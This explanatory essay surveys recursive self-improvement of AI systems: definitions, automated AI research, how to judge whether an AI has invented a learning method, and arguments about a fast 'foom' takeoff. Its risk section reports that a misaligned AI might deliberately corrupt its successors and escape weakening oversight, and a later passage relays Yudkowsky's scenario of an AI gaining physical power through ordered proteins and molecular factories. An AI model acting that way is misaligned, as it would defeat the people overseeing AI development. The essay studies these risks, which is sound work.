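# Recursive self-improvement of AI systems: what would count as inventing a new learning method, and how fast the process could go

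## What recursive self-improvement means and how AI systems are built

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. A partial form is already under way. AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that develop them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by academics, policy researchers and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

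It is still unclear what kinds of work AI systems could take over in AI development. Much of that work is research engineering: writing code, running and debugging experiments, and tuning a system against a measure that someone else has chosen. Occasionally, people have invented a new way for machines to learn, such as reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial from a reward signal instead of from labelled correct answers. Researchers disagree about whether an AI system could invent a new learning method, and about what would count as one. It is also unclear how fast recursive self-improvement could go, and in particular whether it could achieve years of progress in months, weeks or less.

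### Good's argument and Yudkowsky's addition

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later quotations often drop this condition, though Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) keeps it. Good also thought it more probable than not that the machine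 would be built in the twentieth century.

Good only implies that the process repeats. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes out the steps. AI₁ creates AI₂, which creates AI₃, and each is better than its maker at intellectual work in general, including AI research. The argument also needs a premise that the definition does not supply, because AI₂ could be a better designer than AI₁ and still find the next improvement so much harder that each gain is smaller than the last, or the gains could hold up while every round takes years. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied that premise in 2010, in a passage reproduced in Cunningham (2026), *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*. His "proportionality thesis" holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Much of the current dispute about speed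 is over this thesis, and people argue it using estimates of how much extra research effort each further improvement requires.

Good began with a machine already superior to everyone at everything. The loop that exists today begins with systems that do some research tasks well and others badly, so the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's version is more useful here. In 2001 Yudkowsky described a "seed AI" that improves itself. As Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) summarise the idea in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, the system's capacity to improve has to grow, as well as its performance on tasks. A chess program that plays a million games against itself gets better at chess, but not at finding ways to train chess programs. It would meet Yudkowsky's condition if it redesigned its own training procedure and the stronger program that resulted could find a still better one.

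Yudkowsky envisioned seed AI as a system designed to understand and modify itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, an online venue for AI safety research, predicted that self-improvement would be harder for neural networks than for architectures designed for it. Today's leading models are neural networks, and neither people nor the models can read and edit them the way a programmer edits source code. So recursive self-improvement mostly happens indirectly, with a model doing the work of a human researcher to produce a different, newer model.

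### Strict and inclusive definitions

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, put Yudkowsky's distinction into notation. Let Xₖ be whatever part of the system is under modification at version k, Φₖ the feedback on how it performs, and Iₖ the "improver", meaning the mechanism that proposes changes, evaluates them and applies the ones it selects. One round of improvement is then

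Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

If an improver changes a model or its tools but stays the same itself from round to round, the system gets better by a fixed procedure, however many rounds it runs. The process becomes recursive when the improver also gets better. We can't distinguish the two cases by rising scores alone, because a fixed improver can also produce a long series of better agents. A more telling test would give an early improver and a late one the same starting system and resources, then compare what each achieves.

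There is little evidence that AI systems have met this standard. In the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) concludes that in limited settings systems have improved how they produce later updates, but that existing studies do not establish "unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement". Zhang and colleagues judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong level on an older scale by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. On that scale, weak self-improvement happens inside a fixed algorithmic framework and has diminishing returns, while strong self-improvement improves the ability to improve.

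AI companies tend to be strict about a different requirement, that the system works without human direction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet." A system meets the strict definition, which combines both requirements, if it improves the process of improvement without human direction.

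Ord's definition is deliberately broad. It covers cases where people still do almost all of the work and cases where AI does all of it, whether a system edits its own files or builds an entirely new system. It also applies whether capabilities explode, progress speeds up by some multiple, or the gains soon peter out. By this definition, recursive self-improvement began years ago. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, makes the same point in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), noting that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Recursive self-improvement has yet to begin by Anthropic's definition, so a company's announcement that it is close means little until the company says which definition it is using. Cunningham records labels that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has offered for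 the two ends of the range: a "maximalist" version, where an AI autonomously designs its successor, and a "prosaic" one, where the productivity of AI labs speeds up and the speed-ups compound.

Ord's sense is more useful for questions about speed. The strict definition is met only once humans contribute nothing, but progress might accelerate well before then, or not much even afterward.

One possible outcome of the process is an intelligence explosion, which Chan and colleagues define as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. The acceleration could come through hardware (more and better chips) or through software, which they define to include data, algorithms, code and research processes. They concentrate on software because a company can use an improved AI system for research almost at once, while better chips usually take years of manufacturing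 and construction. In a software intelligence explosion, software advances alone produce the acceleration while the stock of chips stays roughly constant. AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems that enlarge it again.

### What improves, and who checks the result

A separate survey with the same main title as Wen's gives a sense of where research stands. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and placed them on two axes. The first axis is the thing a system improves:

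| Category | What changes | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment-time self-evolution | Answers, memory, tools or weights while the system is in use | 393 |
| Training-time self-iteration | The model's weights, through training on data or rewards it generates | 340 |
| Self-evaluation | The judge or test that decides what counts as better | 318 |
| Auto research | The work of AI research itself | 139 |

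The remaining 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety. The counts partly reflect how Chen and colleagues searched, since they ran extra queries for work on self-evaluation. The counts also exclude work that AI companies have not published.

The second axis is how far the loop is closed, which depends on who or what validates an improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic check such as a test suite or a proof checker scores the changes, and people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes with no human review. The axes are independent. For example, an agent may fix its own spelling in a fully closed loop, while a person may check every line of a training algorithm written by an AI.

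Nearly all the papers fall in the middle position, and nearly all study what Chen and colleagues call bounded self-refinement, where the system improves against a fixed external standard. Open-ended self-improvement also changes the standard or the improvement process itself. Very little published work falls in the cell they consider most consequential, where a system rewrites its own definition of "better" and nobody reviews the result. From what the leading companies disclose, their practice is not fully closed either. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that its staff still choose research goals, decide which findings to follow up, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

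### How developers make a model, and where AI could improve the next one

Developers begin with an architecture, which specifies how many numerical parameters the neural network has and how information flows between them. All current frontier models use the Transformer, which processes each piece of a text by drawing on the pieces around it. Architectures are programs, so an automated search can generate variants and score them. Chen and colleagues cite EVOM, a system that evolves actor-critic architectures. These are reinforcement learning networks in which one part chooses actions and another estimates how good the situation is.

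Pre-training comes next. Developers collect and clean an immense body of examples, largely from the internet, and the network predicts each successive fragment of text. After each batch of predictions, an update rule slightly adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have reduced the errors. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes AI as "grown more than designed", the product of repeating a simple optimisation step many times with an enormous amount of computing power. Pre-training produces a base model, which has learned the patterns in its data but has had little training in following instructions.

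Pre-training usually uses more compute than any other stage, so its efficiency matters a lot. Tom Brown, another co-founder of Anthropic, described efficiency gains as "compute multipliers" in a video for investors that Willison (2026) transcribed. With a multiplier of 4, a company can train a model that used to need 100 units of compute with only 25, or spend the full 100 on a model that would have needed 400. AI systems can already look for such savings. Anthropic gives each new model the code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. This task is purely research engineering, with the goal and the measure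 both fixed in advance. A gain on a small model's code may not carry over to a frontier training run, which specialists have already tuned.

Post-training makes the base model useful by training it further on curated examples and then, commonly, by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Pachocki notes that the grader is usually another AI when the aim is good conduct. Chen and colleagues describe A-Evolve-Training, in which an autonomous system ran the whole post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model for four rounds over several weeks, with no human in the loop. The system proposed changes to the data and training recipe, launched the runs, read the evaluations and chose what to keep. Its model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, compared with 0.87 for the best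 human entry. Partway through, candidates were reaching record highs on the system's internal measure without improving on the external one, and the system began to treat such highs as evidence against a candidate. People had still set the objective and the range of options to search.

Engineers call the software around a trained model a harness or scaffold. It includes instructions, tools such as a code editor, stored memory, and the code that controls when to call the model and when to stop. A model running in a loop inside this software is an agent. The harness is the easiest part of the system for an AI to rewrite because it is ordinary, readable code. The Darwin Gödel Machine is an agent that modifies its own code and keeps an archive of versions. Zhang and colleagues point out that it still depends on external benchmarks and on evaluation criteria that people designed.

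Developers run experiments at all of these stages because they rarely know in advance which data mixture, architecture or reward will work. They try options at small scale and use the promising ones in larger runs. Pachocki writes that the results of those larger runs still sometimes surprise them. The scarce skill is deciding what to try next. Anthropic examined 129 moments at which one of its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, had taken a detour, and asked various models what they would have done instead. A separate Claude that could see how the session turned out rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion above the human's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Anthropic picked moments where the human's choice had room for improvement, so the figures track progress between models and do not show that Claude has better research judgement than its users.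 The models were also suggesting only the next step in a project whose goal a person had chosen, which is a narrower task than devising a new learning method.

### Why speed matters for risk

Finding and correcting faults does not automatically speed up when the work that creates them does. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines: AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one recipient at a time. Ord adds that larger jumps in capability between releases would take away society's chance to learn from the ill effects of systems of intermediate power. Human oversight would probably also weaken, because people who do less of the research lose both the opportunities and the expertise to notice problems. Chan and colleagues write that a misaligned system, one with aims its developers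 did not intend, might "poison" the development of its successors, and Ord writes that a single such system could deliberately corrupt all the later ones. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that AI could also speed up safety research. Pachocki, whose company is directing its research towards recursive self-improvement, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

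## What would count as inventing a new learning method

A learning method is a procedure a system uses to change itself in response to data or experience, such as a training objective or the rule that updates a network's parameters. A learning paradigm is a family of methods that pose the learning problem in the same way, as in supervised learning, where every method gets examples with the correct answers attached. An AI system can make a training run much faster without changing either the method or the paradigm, so it helps to have a scale for what the system contributed.

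| Contribution | What people had already settled | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing code | What the code should do | Finding that a training program had been silently ignoring one of its settings |
| Tuning a setting | Which settings exist | Lowering a cap on a model's output scores from 30 to 15 |
| Optimising a given measure | The measure, and usually the algorithm | Rewriting a chip-level routine so that the same calculation takes less time |
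| A new algorithm within a known paradigm | How to pose the learning problem | Muon, a new rule for updating parameters |
| A new paradigm | Little beyond the wish for machines that learn | Reinforcement learning |

The first four examples come from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight chips. Human contestants had missed the bug in the first row for months before an AI system called Station found it. The rows describe what changed, not why. Muon came out of an attempt to reduce training time, so work on a given measure can lead to a new algorithm.

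### How METR graded the speedrun

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, graded all 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026 (METR, 2026). Together, the records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

METR's first scale measures the depth of a change. A shallow change is one like upgrading a software library. A moderate change, such as raising the amount of data per update in three planned phases, takes expertise. A deep change is a novel idea or a non-obvious borrowing from another area. METR's example is Bigram Hash Embedding, which gives each layer of the network extra information about pairs of neighbouring text fragments. A breakthrough is new research that others adopt widely. Muon qualifies because it was used to train the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. The second scale records whether a contestant imported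 the idea unchanged, adapted it substantially, or invented it in the contest.

Shallow and moderate changes contributed a factor of about 21 to the 31-fold speed-up. Because speed-ups multiply, all the deep ideas and breakthroughs together contributed a factor of only about 1.5. Grouped by origin, imported ideas contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0 and invented ideas 1.6. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, when contestants were mostly catching up with published research, but a third of the later records came from inventions.

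Four records credit an AI system alongside a person. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, and as imported or adapted. It cautions that four recent human records picked at random would look much the same, so this is weak evidence that AI systems have shallower ideas.

The grades are one analyst's judgement, made with help from an AI coding tool. They also measure something slightly different from the invention of learning methods. For example, Bigram Hash Embedding is a deep idea, but it changes what the network computes rather than how it learns. The contest could never reward a new paradigm, because every entrant must train a text predictor to the same accuracy. METR's "breakthrough" therefore corresponds to the fourth row of the table, and the fifth row needs an example from elsewhere.

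### What was new in reinforcement learning

Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton developed much of modern reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2019) explains that the method was a new paradigm because it uses a different kind of feedback from supervised learning. A supervised system can measure its error because each label gives the correct output. A reward only rates what the system did, and whoever supplies it need not know the correct action. For example, a robot can be rewarded for the distance it walks even if nobody could write down the right motor commands.

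A reward of 0.6 doesn't show whether another action would have earned 0.9, so the learner must try alternatives. It must also remember which actions worked in which situations, which Barto says separates reinforcement learning from plain search. He considers reinforcement learning a third paradigm, alongside supervised learning and unsupervised learning, which looks for structure in unlabelled data.

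The other new element is time. A chess player who loses on move 60 may have made the fatal mistake on move 22. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, called this the credit-assignment problem in 1961: which of many earlier decisions deserve the credit or blame for a late result? Reinforcement learning poses the task as maximising the total reward still to come,

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

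where Rₜ₊₁ is the reward after step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The value of a situation, V, is the total the learner can expect from there on. If it can estimate values well, it can judge a move at once by whether the move leads somewhere better.

Temporal-difference learning is a way to estimate those values from experience. After each step, the learner makes this update:

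V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)]

Sₜ is the situation at step t, and α sets how far each update moves the estimate. The expression in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and one made a step later with slightly more information.

Suppose a program plays a board game for a reward of 1 if it wins and 0 otherwise. With γ = 1, the value of a position is the chance of winning from it. The program rates position A at 0.50 and moves to position B, which it rates at 0.70. With α = 0.1, the new value of A is 0.50 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.70 − 0.50) = 0.52. The program then wins immediately from B, so the value of B rises to 0.70 + 0.1 × (1 + 0 − 0.70) = 0.73. The next time it goes from A to B, it uses this higher value of B to raise the value of A to 0.541, so the earlier win now affects A as well as B.

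The program improved its estimate of A before the first game ended, using only its own later estimate. Barto identifies this as the unusual feature of temporal-difference methods. Unlike ordinary prediction methods, which learn only from later events, they also learn from their own later predictions.

### Where the pieces came from

The trial-and-error part came from psychology. In 1911 Edward Thorndike proposed the "law of effect", which holds that when a response brings an animal satisfaction, the animal becomes more likely to repeat it in the same situation. In 1948 Alan Turing sketched a machine that would learn from pleasure and pain. Wesley Clark and Belmont Farley simulated a network that learned from reward in 1954, but a year later they had moved on to classifying patterns. According to Barto, trial-and-error learning then largely disappeared from machine learning, partly because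 researchers who were correcting errors against known answers believed they were studying it. He noticed the gap in the late 1970s, while working on a project to assess the physiologist Harry Klopf's hypothesis that individual neurons seek a local form of pleasure.

The mathematics of delayed reward came from optimal control, the study of how best to steer a system over time. In the 1950s Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, which finds the best decision at each stage by working backwards from the end. The standard version needs a full model of the system and repeated passes through every possible state. In the same decade Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program that moved its score for a position closer to the scores of positions that would follow. Both methods passed value backwards from later states to earlier ones, yet Barto found no reference by either man to the other's work.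 Sutton's temporal-difference algorithms refined Samuel's method, though Sutton and Barto fully appreciated the connection only later.

Chris Watkins linked reinforcement learning to Bellman's dynamic programming, as his *Turing Award 2025* recounts. At a conference in 1987, Sutton handed him a 1983 paper on balancing a pole. Watkins read it on the flight home and thought some theory must explain why the algorithm worked. He found one in a 1962 textbook on dynamic programming in his employer's library. The book assumed complete knowledge of the problem, so Watkins asked what an animal inside such a problem could learn if it saw one state at a time. His answer included Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state from experience alone.

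Support for the idea also came from outside computing. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) notes that in 1981 temporal-difference learning explained behaviour that the existing Rescorla-Wagner model of learning could not, and that a 1995 study connected it to the activity of dopamine neurons.

### Reinforcement learning with checked answers

The most influential recent change in how language models learn is harder to place on the scale. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to work through problems before answering, but it did not publish the training recipe. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed recipe of its own in January 2025, in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025).

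DeepSeek started from a pre-trained base model and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. The program compared final answers to math problems with the known ones and ran code against test cases. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for using the required format, regardless of its reasoning. It skipped the usual stage of training on human examples because its researchers suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

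The update rule, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each question 16 times and compares the answers with one another. Each answer gets an "advantage",

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

where rᵢ is the reward for answer i. Ignoring the format reward, suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less so, with limits on how far the model can move at once. If all 16 are wrong, nothing distinguishes them and the rewards give the model nothing to learn from.

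During training, the model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. The model learned these problem-solving strategies through a procedure that people had designed, and it did not invent a learning method of its own.

GRPO is a fairly modest entry in the fourth row of the table. It simplifies an older algorithm, PPO, by using the group's average reward as the benchmark instead of training a second network to estimate value. It still belongs to reinforcement learning, the paradigm Barto and Sutton worked on. DeepSeek's larger contribution was to show openly how well the method worked when applied to a strong language model with automatic checks, which greatly influenced the field. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the AI researcher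 Huan Sun suggests that R1 may have inspired almost all the reinforcement learning on language models in 2025 up to that September.

If an AI system had come up with the same recipe in 2023, it would have been reasonable to credit it with a new algorithm and a very good choice of where to apply an old paradigm. The recipe would have advanced AI more than most new algorithms do, even though the paradigm wasn't new, so novelty and importance should be scored separately.

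### Five tests, and what is wrong with them

These cases suggest what to ask when someone claims that an AI system has invented a learning method:

- Was the idea absent from the system's training data?
- Did the system choose the problem as well as the solution?
- Does the gain hold at equal compute, on other tasks and at larger scale?
- Have other people adopted the method?
- Does the claim state how much of the work people did?

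A yes to all five would be convincing. But each test would also have rejected or delayed recognition of some human inventions.

It is hard to establish that a method was absent from the training data because models train on more text than anyone can check. For example, Google's mathematics agent Aletheia proposed solutions to 212 of 700 supposedly open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, mathematicians could give a clear verdict on 200 of the solutions and found that 13 correctly solved the problem as intended, but 9 of those 13 problems had already been solved. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) relays the research team's explanation that many of the problems were "open" more because the literature was obscure than because they were hard. For the speedrun, METR suggests starting an AI system from the latest record so that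 it cannot simply reproduce a later one it has memorised, but the system could still use ideas it has absorbed from research papers.

An independent rediscovery gives the field nothing new, but it is good evidence of what the discoverer can do. In 1981, for example, Barto and Sutton came across a temporal-difference rule that Ian Witten had published in 1977. A cleaner experiment would be to train a model only on text from before a known invention and see whether it could come up with the same invention.

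The test is harder to apply to methods that combine existing ideas. Watkins built Q-learning from two ideas that were already in print, so a strict reading of the test would disqualify it. The test should require only that the connection between the ideas, and the reason to make it, be missing from the training data. METR already grades roughly this way, counting Bigram Hash Embedding as invented even though it combines a 2017 technique with ideas from a recent DeepSeek project.

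AI systems currently contribute least to choosing the problem. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) describes levels of AI autonomy in mathematics and machine learning research, and even at the highest level a person brings the research idea and sets the goals and measures. In Schlak's *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* (2026), the computer scientist Zitong Yang similarly observes that people still decide which part of the code a self-improving AI should improve. Mathematicians have long valued this part of the work. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) quotes Georg Cantor, the founder of set theory, as ranking the art of posing a question above that of answering it.

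Human inventors rarely come up with their problems entirely on their own. Barto's project was set up to assess Klopf's hypothesis, and Sutton's paper prompted Watkins's work. It makes more sense to ask how far the assignment narrowed the search than whether the inventor chose the problem. "Find a better way for machines to learn" leaves almost everything open, far more than "make this script reach the same accuracy sooner" does.

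Testing a method with equal compute, on other tasks and at larger scale screens out tricks that only work on one small benchmark. The speedrun model has 124 million parameters, while frontier models have hundreds of billions or more. Prime Intellect, a company that ran 18 AI models on a speedrun of this kind, is not strongly convinced that methods found there would scale or be useful in real training. Small experiments can also make a good method look weak. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* describes experiments on algorithms from 2012 to 2023 in which efficiency gains grew with the amount of compute. A method that looks mediocre on eight chips may therefore be valuable on a hundred thousand, but few people can afford to test one at that scale.

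The result also depends on which methods are compared and on what task. Barto concedes that reinforcement learning is slow compared with supervised learning, so it would have lost a test at equal compute on a task with labelled answers. A fairer comparison is between conventional dynamic programming and Gerald Tesauro's 1992 backgammon program, which used reinforcement learning. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, and by Barto's rough calculation dynamic programming would have needed over 1,000 years for a single pass through them on the fastest computers of the day. Tesauro's program came close to the best human players after more than a million games against itself.

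Adoption is the easiest test to check, but also the slowest. R1 passed it within months, but reinforcement learning spent decades on the margins of AI. ACM (2025), the computing society that gives the Turing Award, honoured Barto and Sutton for a series of papers that began in the 1980s. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *Congratulations to 2024 ACM A.M. Turing Award Recipients* dates the major practical advances to the past fifteen years, when researchers combined the old algorithms with deep learning. If AI systems start producing new paradigms, a test that takes decades won't help anyone worried about the next few months. Companies could adopt a new method quickly inside their own labs, but outsiders might not hear about it.

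The speedrun shows how little people usually disclose about the human share of the work. A person shares the credit for each of the four AI records, and METR could not tell how closely people directed the systems, how many attempts failed or how much compute the attempts used. In July 2026 METR added that reports of AI contributions to research favour successes, so it is hard to generalise from them. Developers could fix much of this by publishing their prompts, failed runs and compute use.

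Credit would still be hard to divide between an AI system and the people who helped it. Barto and Sutton commented on drafts of Watkins's thesis, and Peter Dayan later pointed out that Watkins's proof did not show the strongest form of convergence, but Watkins is still credited with inventing Q-learning. Similarly, an AI system should keep the credit for a method if a person only checked its proof, but not if that person suggested the central idea.

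### Were human inventions any less incremental?

One might object that these tests hold AI to a standard that people never met. Temporal-difference learning refined Samuel's method, Q-learning joined two existing lines of work, and GRPO simplified PPO. Progress in general seems similarly incremental. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system has fallen by a factor of about three each year, and attributes such gains largely to many incremental changes and less to breakthroughs.

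The objection is right about algorithms. If Q-learning counts as an invention, a comparable combination by an AI system should count too. Automated searches have already found update rules that are candidates for the fourth row.

Paradigms are different, because the small steps that led to reinforcement learning did not improve any score the field was using. In 1954 Clark and Farley had a network that learned from reward, but they then moved to pattern classification. A system told to improve at classification would probably have done the same. Barto, Sutton and Watkins also worked in small steps, but on a problem that most of the field no longer recognized. Efficiency measures like the threefold figure miss this kind of work because they hold the task constant and measure how efficiently each new method performs it.

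So the size of the steps is a poor guide to whether an AI system has invented a paradigm. Better evidence would be that the system kept working on a problem no existing benchmark rewarded, and could explain why the problem was worth solving.

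## The case for an explosion within days to months

A new learning paradigm could change how fast AI improves as well as what it can do. Some researchers think that one such discovery, or one sufficiently capable AI system, could lead within months, weeks or even days to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people in essentially every field. Both believers and sceptics often call this "foom".

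Yudkowsky expects the explosion to come from an AI that improves its own algorithms and uses each gain to find the next. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, expects it to come from a new and far more efficient way for machines to learn. He thinks reaching superintelligence from there would take little further research by anyone.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a formula that helps compare the two views. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, uses it as a qualitative guide:

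rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If effort grows tenfold while difficulty grows fivefold, the system improves twice as fast. In Yudkowsky's account, effort grows because the AI itself becomes more capable. Byrnes thinks the right discovery would make improvement so easy that no extra effort would be needed.

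### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses a nuclear reactor to illustrate the question of how much further improvement an AI gets from reinvesting each improvement. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. The rise was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the breakdown of fission products. Without them the average would have been 0.9946. Had the immediate neutrons alone brought it to 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. The speed of growth therefore depends on both the size of each gain and the delay before it produces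 the next. For an AI, that delay is long if it must wait for new chip factories and short if it can improve by rewriting its own software.

Yudkowsky describes three outcomes. If k is below 1, the process fizzles. For example, if the return on an amount of work is its natural logarithm, an AI that invests 1,000 units gets back 6.908. Adding that to the original investment raises the return only to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. If k is slightly above 1, AI compounds steadily, more like the world economy. The third outcome, an explosion, needs k well above 1 and a short delay.

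His explosion rests on four premises:

1. An AI can make major gains by doing better computer science than its inventors. This doesn't require a new learning paradigm, though a basic breakthrough by human researchers is one of the ways he thinks the process could start.
2. It can make those gains on computers it already has or can quickly obtain. This premise depends on existing chips. Yudkowsky adds that a large enough increase in computing power might itself push k above 1, because better algorithms are worth more on more hardware.
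3. It can keep reinvesting the gains until it is far better than people at solving problems.
4. It can turn that advantage into physical power, starting from existing technology. His example was an AI that works out how proteins fold, orders custom proteins from online laboratories and uses them to build molecular factories.

Later events have weakened the example for the last premise. AlphaFold, a specialised AI system, largely solved the prediction of protein structures in 2020, but that was not enough to produce molecular factories. A superintelligence might still find another route to them.

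Yudkowsky wrote that the period between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence might last "months or years, or days or seconds".

### The comparison of apes and humans

The main evidence for the third premise comes from human evolution. Natural selection has no foresight, and it worked in basically the same way as our ancestors became more intelligent. Yet Yudkowsky sees no sign in the fossil record that each gain in intelligence took ten times as long as the one before. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, so the gains did not require exponentially larger brains either.

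Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's energy use, which is roughly 20% of the body's total. A mutation might let the brain do the same thinking on 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, evolution would favor the saving and the brain would shrink. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, which suggests that better neural algorithms made extra brain tissue more valuable. He accepts that this is very little evidence about the size of the returns.

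Natural selection improved brains by applying a fairly steady pressure from outside. A self-improving AI would use its own intelligence to improve itself, so the pressure would increase as it became more intelligent. Yudkowsky therefore expects such systems either to stall without outside help or to take off, with perhaps only a narrow range in between.

Yudkowsky offers computer chips as a simpler illustration. Suppose human researchers double computing speed every 18 months. If the researchers themselves ran on those computers, the next doubling would take 9 months, then 4.5, and the infinite series of doublings would finish within 36 months. He does not treat this as a forecast, and the series works only if the cycles can keep getting shorter.

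One objection is that humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees largely because language and writing let knowledge accumulate across people and centuries, a transition a species can make only once. Yudkowsky replies that humans may be barely past that transition, since AIs could copy complete skills to thousands of duplicates. But he concedes that going from no accumulation to a little might be worth far more than going from a little to a lot.

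Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raises a different objection in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so human ability could jump once selection began to favour something close to it. AI developers want useful intelligence the whole time, so they should pick up the easy gains as they go. This weakens the case for a sudden leap, though it leaves the evidence about brain size and energy mostly intact.

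### Hanson's many small innovations

Yudkowsky debated these questions with the economist Robin Hanson in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. Hanson held that progress comes from many small innovations spread over many firms, so any one AI project produces only a tiny fraction of the improvements it uses. He also argued that a project earns more by selling an innovation to everyone than by keeping it secret, so no single system gets far ahead.

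Hanson estimated how fast the next jump in growth would be from the pattern of four earlier ones, which came with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He concluded that it would take a few years at most, and that after it the economy would double every week to every month. He and Yudkowsky disagreed more about whether one project could take over than about whether the world could change quickly.

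Yudkowsky replied that growth rates recorded with human researchers would not hold once the researchers themselves improved. He also thought Hanson was modelling the least valuable investment. Hanson imagined adding workers by running copies of human minds on computers, while Yudkowsky expected larger gains from making minds faster, bigger or better designed. Greater numbers don't always make up for less skill. The chess champion Garry Kasparov, for example, once beat a team of thousands of people from around the world. Hanson answered that theories about the distant future are easy to invent, so people should first test them on things they know well.

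Brain emulation has made much less progress than machine learning since then. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander says this probably makes Hanson's position less relevant than it was in 2008. But the argument about sharing does not depend on emulation. Countries that are behind can catch up by copying others' technology, whereas chimpanzees fell further behind humans because they could not copy the genes that improved human brains. An AI project's lead likewise depends on whether its rivals can copy its improvements. Yudkowsky expected AI designs to be too different for much sharing, although the success of open-source chess programs made him take Hanson's scenario more seriously.

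Language models have so far looked more like the countries. DeepSeek published its recipe for a reasoning model only four months after OpenAI released o1. That is quick for most industries, but it would be far too slow to stop a leader whose AI could reach superintelligence in a few weeks.

### Christiano's weaker version first

Christiano argues that people will usually build a slightly worse version of a powerful technology before the full version. A slightly worse version of a superhuman AI would be very valuable, so companies would use it and invest in improving it. By the time the full version arrived, weaker AI would already have transformed the world.

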